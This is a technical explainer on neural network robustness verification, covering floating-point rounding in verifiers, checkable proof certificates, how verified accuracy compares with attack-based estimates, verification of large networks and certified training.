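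#### Using whole-number arithmetic

Fixed-point networks store every value as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers stay within range, which removes the effect that the order detectors exploit. Jia and Rinard suggest making the steps larger than any possible implementation error, so that rounding restores each result to its exact value. A verifier can then analyse the same calculation the deployed network performs.

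The guarantee applies only if the organisation deploys the fixed-point network, and converting an existing network can change the labels it assigns. Researchers also know less about training fixed-point networks to be robust, and exact arithmetic doesn't make the search easier. Binarized networks, such as the traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP, are the extreme case because they use mostly +1 and −1.

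#### Modelling the rounding

Another remedy is to account for the network's rounding in the proof. Most leading verifiers don't do this. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, CORA and NNV assume exact arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its bounds outwards, which protects its own calculations from rounding errors.

Murray's new certifier requires the margin at the starting input to exceed

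L·ε + E,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact network, ε is the radius and E is a proven limit on how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere in the region. This is a safety allowance calculated for the particular network. The certifier rejected every verdict that Murray had shown to be false. He checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an ordinary Python program without such a proof.

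Accounting for single-precision rounding reduced verified accuracy only slightly on MNIST, from 95.40% to 95.17%, but much more on CIFAR-10, from 35.95% to 16.96%. Measuring the actual errors with a double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. In half precision, which many systems use to save time and memory, the certifier proved nothing. So far, it supports only fully connected ReLU networks.

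ERAN, an older verifier, loses far more of its verified images when it models rounding. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it verified 41.26% of images without modeling single-precision rounding and 0.02% with it. This comparison used a smaller region than Murray's own tests, so an unusually large radius does not explain the drop.

Analysing the program code directly would capture details that a mathematical description of the network omits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. One example is SoftSign, a function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in single precision. Murray notes that software verifiers are still limited to small networks.

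The order of additions remains a problem if it can vary from run to run. Szász and his co-authors prove that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the verifier follows the same fixed order, precision and rounding rules as the network. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. In slides from February, Continental (2026), a car-parts supplier that works with the group, announced two verifiers designed to cover different orders, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which had not yet been published. The alternative is to make the deployed system deterministic. *TAO* (2025) describes software that can reproduce a calculation exactly on different graphics cards, but this makes the calculation considerably slower and requires considerable engineering work.

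#### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record why it reached a "robust" verdict, so that a much simpler program can check the reasoning. For verifiers that split a region and solve linear problems, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the record as a tree. The tree's branches are the splits the verifier made, and each final piece of the region has a list of numbers that the program can use to confirm that the piece contains no counterexample.

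These numbers rely on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement. Take network B and the piece from 0 to 0.7, where only the ReLU at 0.6 can be on. Its output y is at most x/7, and the margin is 1 − 8y. A counterexample would therefore have to satisfy

8y ≥ 1, y ≤ x/7, x ≤ 0.7.

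Multiplying these by 1, 8 and 8/7 and adding them gives 1 ≤ 0.8, which is false. The numbers 1, 8 and 8/7 are the certificate for this piece. The checker has to confirm that y ≤ x/7 holds throughout the piece, do the multiplication and addition, and repeat this for the piece from 0.7 to 1. It must also confirm that the two pieces cover the whole interval. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the numbers or why it split at 0.7.

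The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which could introduce the kind of error the checker is meant to catch. Researchers have since written a separate checker in Imandra, a language suited to formal proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and describes proving a whole mature verifier correct as close to infeasible. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions that would work with different solvers. It also proves that the certificate for a piece described by d variables needs at most d + 1 inequalities; the example above has two variables and uses three inequalities.

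The number of pieces is harder to limit. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can grow exponentially with the number of units, so storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. Few verifiers produce such proofs. The VNN-COMP organisers say that requiring them is a long-term goal.

A checked proof also covers only the network that its inequalities describe. If they describe exact arithmetic, the deployed network can still fail even when the proof is flawless, as happened with the formally verified certifier that Murray studied. For a network that runs in floating point, the evaluator needs a proven limit on the rounding error and a margin larger than that limit.

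## Comparing verified robustness with attack-based estimates

An evaluator who runs both an attack and a verifier on the same test images usually gets two different figures. The attack gives an empirical robust accuracy, and the verifier gives a verified accuracy, which is the share of test images it proves free of counterexamples. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so neither figure can be off by more than the gap between them.

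### Why the true value lies in between

A sound verifier never proves an input robust if its region contains a counterexample, so every input it proves is truly robust. An attack can't find a counterexample where none exists, so every truly robust input survives it. Counting the inputs in each group gives

verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

This holds even if the verifier is incomplete and the attack is weak, although the two figures may be far apart. If the verifier proves nothing and the attack finds no adversarial examples, the range runs from 0% to the accuracy on unchanged images.

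In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues derive the same range but call its lower end "empirical robust accuracy", a term that usually refers to the upper end. Readers who see the term should check whether the figure comes from attacks or proofs.

The same reasoning applies to d, the distance from an input to its nearest counterexample. If a verifier proves the network robust at radius r and an attack finds a counterexample at distance u, then

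r < d ≤ u.

A complete verifier can narrow this range by repeatedly testing a radius halfway between r and u. Suppose an attack on network A, starting from 0.3, has found the counterexample at 0.7, so that d is at most 0.4. The verifier proves robustness at radius 0.2 and then at 0.3. At radius 0.35 it finds the counterexample at 0.65. These three tests show that d lies between 0.3 and 0.35; its true value is 0.35.

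An input is robust at radius ε exactly when d, the distance to its nearest adversarial example, is greater than ε, so the distances for a whole test set give the robust accuracy at every radius. Suppose that for five correctly classified images, d is known only to lie in the ranges 0.02–0.03, 0.05–0.08, 0.09–0.12, 0.11–0.13 and 0.15–0.30. At radius 0.1, two images are certainly robust, two are not and one is undecided, so the robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. At radius 0.04 it is exactly 80%, because none of the ranges contains 0.04.

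### What has to match

The comparison is valid only if the attack and the verifier address the same question. Five things have to match:

- **The network.** Both figures must come from the same weights. An evaluator can't pair a certificate for a smoothed classifier with an attack on the original network.
- **The test inputs.** Both figures need the same images and the same denominator. They also need the same definition of success. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for example, counts even a misclassified image as robust if its label never changes.
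- **The region.** The norm, the radius and the permitted pixel values must agree.
- **The preprocessing.** Many networks divide pixel values by their standard deviation first. If that is 0.25, a radius of 0.1 after the division corresponds to only 0.025 on the original scale.
- **The arithmetic.** A change of precision can switch on the hidden failures in the networks that Szász and colleagues built. For an ordinary network, it matters mainly when a margin is very close to zero.

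The verifier and the attack can cover different regions, as long as the verifier's region contains the attack's. The true robust accuracy for either region then lies between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. An evaluator can therefore prove robustness on the continuum and attack with 8-bit images. If the attack covers the larger region, these bounds may not hold. In the earlier example, a verifier that checks only the six sensor readings proves network A robust, but an attack on the continuum finds the adversarial input 0.7.

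A simple check is to compare the results image by image. If the verifier has proved an image robust and the attack has broken it, either the settings differ or one of the results is wrong. The totals can hide such conflicts, since a verified accuracy of 48% and an empirical robust accuracy of 60% look consistent even if the attack broke three of the images that the verifier proved robust.

### An evaluation of 100 images

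Suppose an evaluator tests a network on 100 images, first with an attack and then with a complete verifier on the images that survive:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| The network misclassifies the unchanged image | 5 |
| The attack finds a counterexample | 35 |
| The verifier finds a counterexample that the attack missed | 4 |
| The verifier proves robustness | 48 |
| The verifier reaches its time limit | 8 |

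After the attack, 60 images remain, so the empirical robust accuracy is 60%. The four new counterexamples lower the upper limit on the true robust accuracy to 56%, and it could be as low as 48% if none of the eight undecided images is robust. The attack's estimate was therefore 4 to 12 percentage points too high. The attack found counterexamples for 35 of the 39 to 47 correctly classified images that have one, or 74% to 90%.

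Extrapolating from the 52 images the verifier settled is not a reliable way to narrow the range, because the eight it left undecided are not a random sample of the 60. The search was hardest on those eight, perhaps because their lowest margins are close to zero. The verifier found counterexamples for 4 of the 52 settled images, about 8%. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one of the undecided images to be vulnerable, but the actual share could be much higher.

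The range from 48% to 56% also applies only to these 100 images. If the evaluator drew them at random from a larger collection, the 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 10 points either way, so robust accuracy on the whole collection could plausibly be from about 38% to 66%. Testing 10,000 images reduces the margin of error to about one point.

#### The order of work

Evaluators usually run the cheapest methods first:

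1. Run the network on the unchanged images and set aside those it misclassifies.
2. Attack the rest, preferably with several kinds of attack, and set aside those with a valid counterexample.
3. Compute fast bounds on the survivors, such as interval or linear bounds, and set aside those that these bounds prove robust.
4. Run a complete search, usually branch and bound, on whatever remains.

In the example, fast bounds might prove 30 of the 60 remaining images robust in a few seconds each, leaving 30 for the complete search. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the eight timeouts alone take more than two hours. Without the attack, the verifier would also have to find the 35 counterexamples that the attack found, and some of those images might time out too. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced the split constraints now used in α,β-CROWN. In one of its comparisons, it skips images for which PGD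 has already found an adversarial example.

An attack is worth running even when a complete verifier is available, because the verifier may run out of time. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on one digit-classification network with three mixed-integer solvers. With the commercial solver Gurobi, the verifier reached a definite answer for every image and found that the network misclassified 4.38% of them, either as given or after an allowed perturbation. With the free solver GLPK, it had found such errors on only 3.50% of the images when time ran out, fewer than the 4.11% found by the PGD attack.

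Fast bounds can also add proofs that a slower method misses. Maleki and colleagues combined a fast verifier based on linear programming with a slower one based on semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds but needs much more computation. On digit images, the slower method alone certified 22% in 156 minutes. Running the fast method first raised this to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. The fast method added proofs because the slower one often failed to converge. An attack put the upper limit on the share of robust images at 48%, so 12% of the images remained undecided.

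Another useful check is to run the verifier on a few images for which the attack has already found adversarial examples. If it reports any of them as robust, there is a bug or the verifier and the attack are using different settings.

#### Reporting timeouts

The safest report gives all five counts from the table, together with the region, the attack settings, the time limit and the hardware. A reader can then calculate any percentage. A single percentage can mislead, because there are several plausible ways to calculate it:

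| Calculation | Result | What is wrong with it as "verified accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 100 images | 48% | nothing |
| 48 of 92, leaving out timeouts | 52% | assumes that undecided images resemble the others |
| 56 of 100, counting timeouts as robust | 56% | gives an upper limit |
| 48 of 60, counting only images that survived the attack | 80% | measures how often the verifier succeeds, not the network's robustness |

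*FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness to changes in a few pixels. It verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate cases (87.8%), with a limit of 1,800 seconds per case, or 3,600 for the largest network. Verification quickly becomes harder as more pixels are allowed to change. The method verified 99.8% of the candidates for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five. The overall rate therefore depends on how many cases with each pixel limit the researchers included.

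### Measured gaps in distance

The most direct way to measure an attack's error is to find the nearest counterexample exactly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for a digit-classification network with three hidden layers of 24 units. For each of ten images, they targeted all nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases. In each case, Carlini and Wagner's attack supplied a counterexample. Reluplex then searched for closer ones, repeatedly halving the range of possible distances until it was narrower than 0.001. The researchers repeated the test on an adversarially trained version of the network.

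| Network and norm | Cases finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, nearest counterexample | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was close to optimal on average, except in the third row, where too few cases finished to draw a conclusion. In individual cases, though, the nearest counterexample was often 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it tended to do badly for others on the same image. The gradient had led it away from the nearest counterexample towards a local minimum, and random starting steps helped little.

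On the ordinary network, the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.042 in the 38 cases Reluplex finished and 0.063 over all 90, which implies about 0.078 in the 52 that timed out. Reluplex therefore tended to finish where counterexamples were close. The attack's error in the more robust cases is unknown and may well be different.

Fast bounds have usually been much further from the true distance than attacks have. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared PGD with linear-programming verifiers on ten images of digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distance to PGD's counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the radius the verifiers could prove. For networks trained for verification, it was less than 1.5 times that radius. These ranges don't show how much of the difference came from the attack, but the results of Carlini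 and colleagues suggest that loose bounds caused most of it.

### Measured gaps in accuracy

A small error in distance can cause a large error in accuracy if many images have their nearest counterexample just inside the radius. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and an image's nearest counterexample is at 0.095. If the best counterexample an attack finds is 12% farther away, at about 0.106, it lies outside the region and the image is wrongly counted as robust.

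Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on full test sets by comparing PGD with their complete verifier. All figures in the table are percentages of test images, and a range means that some searches timed out. The networks in the first four rows have the same architecture, and each was trained for the radius shown.

| Network | L∞ radius | Correct without a change | Correct under PGD | True robust accuracy |
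|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional, trained for verification | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 |
| Same architecture and training | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 |
| Same architecture and training | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 |
| Same architecture and training | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 |
| Digits, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 99.04 | 95.90 | 92.79–95.79 |
| Digits, one hidden layer, trained for verification | 0.1 | 95.82 | 88.49 | 69.19–85.64 |
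| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained for verification | 2/255 | 60.86 | 51.77 | 49.80–50.16 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for verification | 8/255 | 27.07 | 23.48 | 22.40–22.71 |

The error in PGD's estimates for the first four networks grew from 0.3 points at radius 0.1 to almost 10 points at radius 0.4. A modern attack suite would probably have been more accurate, so the table shows how misleading a single attack can be but doesn't measure how well current attacks perform.

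#### Which images the attack misses

Averages leave out how robustness varies from image to image. Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest counterexample and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD almost always succeeded when the nearest counterexample was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the radius. This is likely because PGD can then reach a counterexample from only a small part of the region.

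The pattern suggests that training a network so that its counterexamples lie just inside the radius can make it look more robust than it is. SoundnessBench, the verifier test by Zhou and colleagues, does almost exactly this by planting counterexamples at 98 to 100% of the radius. Some ordinary robust training may have a milder form of this effect. At any given distance well inside the radius, PGD succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger radii.

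An average can also hide images that a defence has made less robust. Carlini and colleagues compared the ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 35 cases where verification finished for both. Adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest counterexample from 0.039 to 0.165, but in seven cases it reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average. Finding such cases requires distances for many images. To reduce computation, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) verifies groups of similar inputs together instead of one at a time.

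### Finding the cause of a gap

A wide gap between verified and empirical accuracy can come from a weak attack, loose bounds, timeouts or some combination of these. The simplest way to tell them apart is to improve one method at a time. If a stronger attack lowers the empirical accuracy, the old attack was weak, and if a tighter verifier raises the verified accuracy, the old bounds were loose.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) provides a striking example of loose bounds. It compares several verifiers with PGD on the first 200 test images for each of nine networks, using L2 regions. The table shows four of them, with the share of images that each verifier proved robust:

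| Network | L2 radius | PGD | β-CROWN | Simple Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 36% | 29% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 3% | 33% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |

On the large MNIST network, β-CROWN and PGD together show only that the true robust accuracy is between 0% and 84%. SDP-CROWN raises the lower bound to 79.5%, so at least 79.5 points of the original 84-point gap came from β-CROWN failing to verify robust inputs rather than from PGD missing adversarial examples.

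This is because ordinary linear bounds fit their lines over the box that encloses the L2 ball, while SDP-CROWN fits them to the ball itself with little extra computation. For n inputs, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, a factor of 28 for a small digit image. All the networks had been retrained to have small Lipschitz constants, which explains why even the simple Lipschitz bound did well. On the fully connected network, however, a much slower semidefinite method proved 53% of images robust, nearly matching PGD's estimate of 54%. No single verifier was best on every network, which is another reason to combine their proofs.

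If a complete verifier reports its timeouts, and the evaluator adds the verifier's counterexamples to the attack's, the remaining gap equals the share of images that timed out. On the digit network with one hidden layer, 16.45% of images timed out, which is the difference between 69.19% and 85.64%. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. Accuracy on unchanged images fell only from 95.82% to 95.78%, but timeouts fell to 3.23% and the range narrowed to 81.74–84.97%. The new range applies only to the altered network, but it shows that much of the difficulty of verification came from weights that contributed little to accuracy.

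A verifier may time out because its bounds are loose, which makes it split more often. The evaluator can check for this on each undecided image by comparing two limits on the lowest margin in the region. The verifier's bound is the lower limit, and the lowest margin the attack has found is the upper limit. If these are −0.01 and 0.02, the limits are close, and a longer run may settle the case. If they are −50 and 2, the bounds are very loose, and a different verifier will probably help more than extra time. *Beta-CROWN* plots the two limits against each other for 100 images on each of two networks.

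None of these checks reveals a weak attack if the verifier can't determine whether the network is robust on the images where the attack fails. For example, Croce and colleagues reduced the estimated robust accuracy of one MNIST network from 53.6% to 3.2%. Without their attack or a much better verifier, an evaluator could have attributed the whole gap between the earlier estimate and the verified accuracy to the verifier's loose bounds.

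### Why leaderboard figures don't combine

The leading empirical and verified figures for CIFAR-10 come from different networks, so they don't give a range for either network's robustness. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robustness to attacks, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists 71.1% as the best result. A copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website gives the same network 93.27% accuracy on unchanged images. CodeSOTA's list has only three entries and omits Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which reached about 74% in 2024. Most robust networks score lower, and those in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64%.

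Verified accuracy at the same radius is much lower. In 2023, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported about 35% for a ReLU network trained for verification. The 35% and 74% figures come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper limits on a single robust accuracy for CIFAR-10. For example, the residual network in Tjeng and colleagues' table has a verified accuracy of 22.4% at this radius, but it classifies only 27.07% of unchanged images correctly, so its true robust accuracy must be far below 74%. A lower limit for the network that scores 74% under attack has to come from verifying that network.

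Each figure supports a conclusion by itself. The 35% figure means that at least one network has a true robust accuracy of 35% or more on the tested images. The 74% figure is an upper limit on one network's robust accuracy and does not limit what other networks could achieve.

The two leaderboards also reward different kinds of training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that adversarial training usually gives better accuracy on both unchanged and attacked images, but produces networks that are hard to verify. Training for verification makes proofs easier but often lowers accuracy. The gap between 35% and 74% therefore comes partly from differences between the networks and partly from the errors of the two evaluation methods.

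Carlini and colleagues found their adversarially trained network easier to verify than the ordinary one. This and the previous finding can both hold if adversarial training makes a network easier to verify than ordinary training does, but not as easy as training for verification does.

### Whether attacks are good enough for ranking

An attack's errors may matter little if they affect all networks about equally, since the ranking would still be right. Some evidence supports this. In the 35 cases where exact search finished on both of Carlini and colleagues' networks, adversarial training increased robustness by a factor of 4.3 as measured by the attack and 4.2 as measured by the exact distances. Tjeng and colleagues tested a large and a small convolutional network with the same training at radius 0.3. PGD put the large one ahead by 3.0 points, and its actual lead was about 1.6.

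Ranking two networks by attack-based estimates is unreliable when the estimates differ by less than their possible error. At radius 0.1, PGD estimated robust accuracy at 95.90% for the small digit network with adversarial training and 95.89% for the one trained for verification. The second network's true robust accuracy is 95.62%, while the first one's could be anywhere from 92.79% to 95.79%, so either could be more robust.

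Verification can sometimes settle such a comparison without finishing. If one network's verified accuracy is higher than another's empirical robust accuracy, it is certainly the more robust of the two on those test images. *Beta-CROWN* gives both figures for four versions of a CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ radius of 2/255, on the same 200 images:

| Network | Verified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
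| CNN-A-Adv | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 41.5% | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5% | 57.5% |

CNN-A-Mix-4 is certainly more robust on these images than CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv-4, because its verified accuracy of 50.5% is higher than their accuracies under PGD, 50.0% and 49.5%. The guaranteed margin over CNN-A-Adv is only one image, so a different sample could reverse the order. CNN-A-Mix is three points ahead of CNN-A-Adv under PGD, but the verifier proved robustness on fewer images for CNN-A-Mix, and the true order is unknown.

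Comparing training methods is harder still, because each method can produce many different networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks that differ only in the random seed used in training. Melis and colleagues report that their method improves certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over a related method. Whether the method deserves credit for a gain of that size depends on how much certified accuracy varies between seeds.

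A more serious objection is that attacks may do worse on networks other than those where researchers have measured small gaps. Exact results exist only where verification succeeded, which favours small networks, networks trained for verification and images with nearby counterexamples. There is a hint of this problem in the data from Tjeng and colleagues. Among their five digit networks at radius 0.1, the one with the most timeouts also had the largest proven error under PGD, at least 2.85 points. On the two networks they settled completely, the errors were 0.27 and 0.71 points. Five networks are too few to establish a trend, but they do not support the assumption that attacks work equally well on networks that are hard to verify.

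Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence which fails on large problems will probably also fail on small ones, where a verifier can expose the failure. Failure on a small network is therefore a good reason to distrust a defence, but success is weaker evidence that it works, since a larger network may contain counterexamples that both the attack and the small-scale test miss.

Attacks seem good enough to separate networks whose results differ widely under several kinds of attack, especially if the networks have similar architectures and training. When no verifier can check any of the networks, attacks can't reliably rank those that differ by only a few points. An evaluator can still publish such a ranking if they label it as a ranking by performance against the named attacks.

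## Networks too large to search exhaustively

When complete search times out on most inputs, an evaluator can still prove a narrower claim. The usual options are to shrink the search region, verify one part of the system, or retrain the network to make it easier to verify.

### Shrinking the region

How long a proof takes depends less on the size of the network than on how much of it can change within the region. VNN-COMP includes several large networks with narrow regions. The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

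| Benchmark | Largest network | What may change | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters | between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN (generated road scenes) | 68 million | five inputs to an image generator | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 7.4 million | the camera's position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |

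A proof about a few pixels covers changes to only those pixels, which the VGG16 benchmark selects at random. A 224 by 224 image has about 3 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, so a proof for one random set offers little protection against an attacker who can choose which five to change. An evaluator can add a second proof that covers every pixel at a very small radius, but the two proofs together still leave out images in which five pixels change a lot and all the others change slightly.

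Regions with one parameter are easier to extend. MetaRoom allows the camera to move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or to turn by angles such as 0.00025 degrees, which are far smaller than a real robot's movements. But an evaluator could cover a whole degree of rotation by verifying 2,000 neighbouring intervals, each 0.0005 degrees wide. At the benchmark's average limit of about three and a half minutes per question, this would take at most five days for one image on one machine. With two parameters, the same approach would need four million pieces.

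MetaRoom also encloses the true set of camera views in a larger box, where each pixel can range independently between its lowest and highest values over the movement. As with rotations, some of the six counterexamples may therefore be images that no camera position produces.

The cGAN benchmark reduces the number of inputs to search by including an image generator in the network. The generator draws a road scene from a requested distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over a small range of the five inputs. Five inputs are far easier to search than thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only pictures that this generator can draw, which may not include a real photograph with glare or dirt on the lens.

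### Verifying one component

An evaluator who can't verify a whole system may be able to verify a small part of it. In the safeNLP benchmark for text, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the embeddings into two classes. The verifier analyses only the small network. One version of the benchmark deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other with medical queries.

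Each region in the benchmark is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a set of variants of one sentence, all of which should keep the sentence's meaning. Some variants have changed characters or words, and a language model rewrites others completely. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right label throughout the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled every case, but about three in five boxes contained a counterexample.

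The proofs don't cover every paraphrase, since one outside the generated set may have an embedding outside the box. They also don't cover Sentence-BERT, which might give two sentences with different meanings almost the same embedding. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that the small network misclassifies, and there may be no sentence with that embedding.

The box is useful for sentences that aren't on the list, since the listed variants could have been checked by running the whole system on each one. The system can compute a new sentence's embedding and check whether it lies in a proved box. If it does, the proof guarantees which label the classifier will give, but that label is correct only if the sentence really belongs with the others in that box. The researchers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language systems, though a proof about the filter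 doesn't limit what the larger system does with the sentences that pass.

Verifying a smaller substitute for the real network is weaker still. The competition's object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 cases, but none of the proofs applies to the original YOLOv2.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Certified training can make a network much easier to verify, if the developer is willing to retrain it. While adversarial training teaches a network to resist the points that an attack finds, certified training computes bounds on the scores over the whole region at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds.

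The most successful versions use interval bounds, the simplest and loosest kind. They are loose because the ranges widen with each layer. If every input can move by ε, a unit's weighted sum can move by up to ε times the total magnitude of its weights. For a unit with 3,072 inputs and an average weight magnitude of 0.02, that is about 0.5 when ε is 2/255 and 1.9 when ε is 8/255.

Two tiny networks show how training can tighten the bounds. Both have a margin of exactly 3 for every input x from 0 to 1. The first computes it as 3·ReLU(x + 1) − 3·ReLU(x), and the second has 3 as a constant. Interval bounds give the first a lowest margin of 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 0, which doesn't prove that its margin is positive. They give the second a lowest margin of 3. Ordinary training gives both networks the same loss because their outputs are identical, but certified training favours the second because it computes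 the loss from the bound.

The training program combines the interval bounds into the worst set of scores they allow and computes the cross-entropy of those scores. The result is at least as high as the loss at any point in the region. Training usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually, since bounds at the full radius would be too loose at first for the network to learn from.

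Training with interval bounds lowers accuracy on unchanged images, because the network has to avoid large weights that cancel one another, even when they would help it tell classes apart. Newer methods lose less accuracy by using the bounds less strictly. SABR computes them only for a small box around a point that PGD has found, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss at PGD's point. SABR's training loss isn't a valid bound for the whole region, but this doesn't affect the final guarantee, which comes from a complete verifier after training.

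Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for the best settings of each method. The table shows some of the resulting networks:

| Images and L∞ radius | Training | Correct without a change | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | interval bounds | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | interval bounds | 71.40% | 55.54% |
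| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | interval bounds | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | interval bounds | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The loss of accuracy is small on digits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the SABR network misclassifies 44% of unchanged photographs, compared with about 7% for the network that leads the attack-based leaderboard at the same radius. Few developers would accept that loss for a guarantee on a third of the images. The trade is more reasonable at 2/255, where the network has 82% accuracy and the verifier proves 64% of images robust.

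These figures are probably a little too high because Kaulen and colleagues followed the usual practice in this field and chose the settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

Making a network more accurate can also make it harder to verify, even after certified training. Among the six networks Kaulen prepared for the 2026 competition, widening one CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy at 2/255 from 83.54% to 85.37% but lowered its verified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. Verification also timed out more often on the wider network. If we count timeouts as undecided, true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one, so either could be more robust.

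Longer time limits reduce such uncertainty but take much more computing time. In the study of training methods, cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image didn't change which settings came out best. At 2/255, it reduced the total verification time for the SABR networks from 1,585 to 227 hours. A developer can therefore use short limits while choosing a network and long ones for the final evaluation.

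### Why verified transformers are small

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. A vision transformer divides an image into patches. In each attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value for every patch, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies one patch's query by the keys of all the patches to get scores, converts the scores to weights with softmax, and averages the values using those weights.

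*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies the softmax and the products computed in attention as the main difficulties in verifying transformers. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose a query and a key both equal x, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Their product is x², which is never negative, but interval bounds treat the two as unrelated and allow any product from −1 to 1.

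Softmax is hard to bound because raising one weight lowers the others. Suppose an attention step takes a weighted average of the values 1, 2 and 5, and each of the three scores can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Bounding each weight separately shows only that the average is at least 1.24, because it lets all three weights be low at once. The true minimum is 2.04, which occurs when the scores for 1 and 2 are highest and the score for 5 is lowest.

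Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that the minimum always has this form. After sorting the values, a verifier only has to decide where to switch from the highest scores to the lowest, so the number of cases grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of doubling with each added patch. No method that uses only the range of each score can give a tighter bound, so further improvement has to come from the connections between scores, or between scores and values. The tests used attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are small problems.

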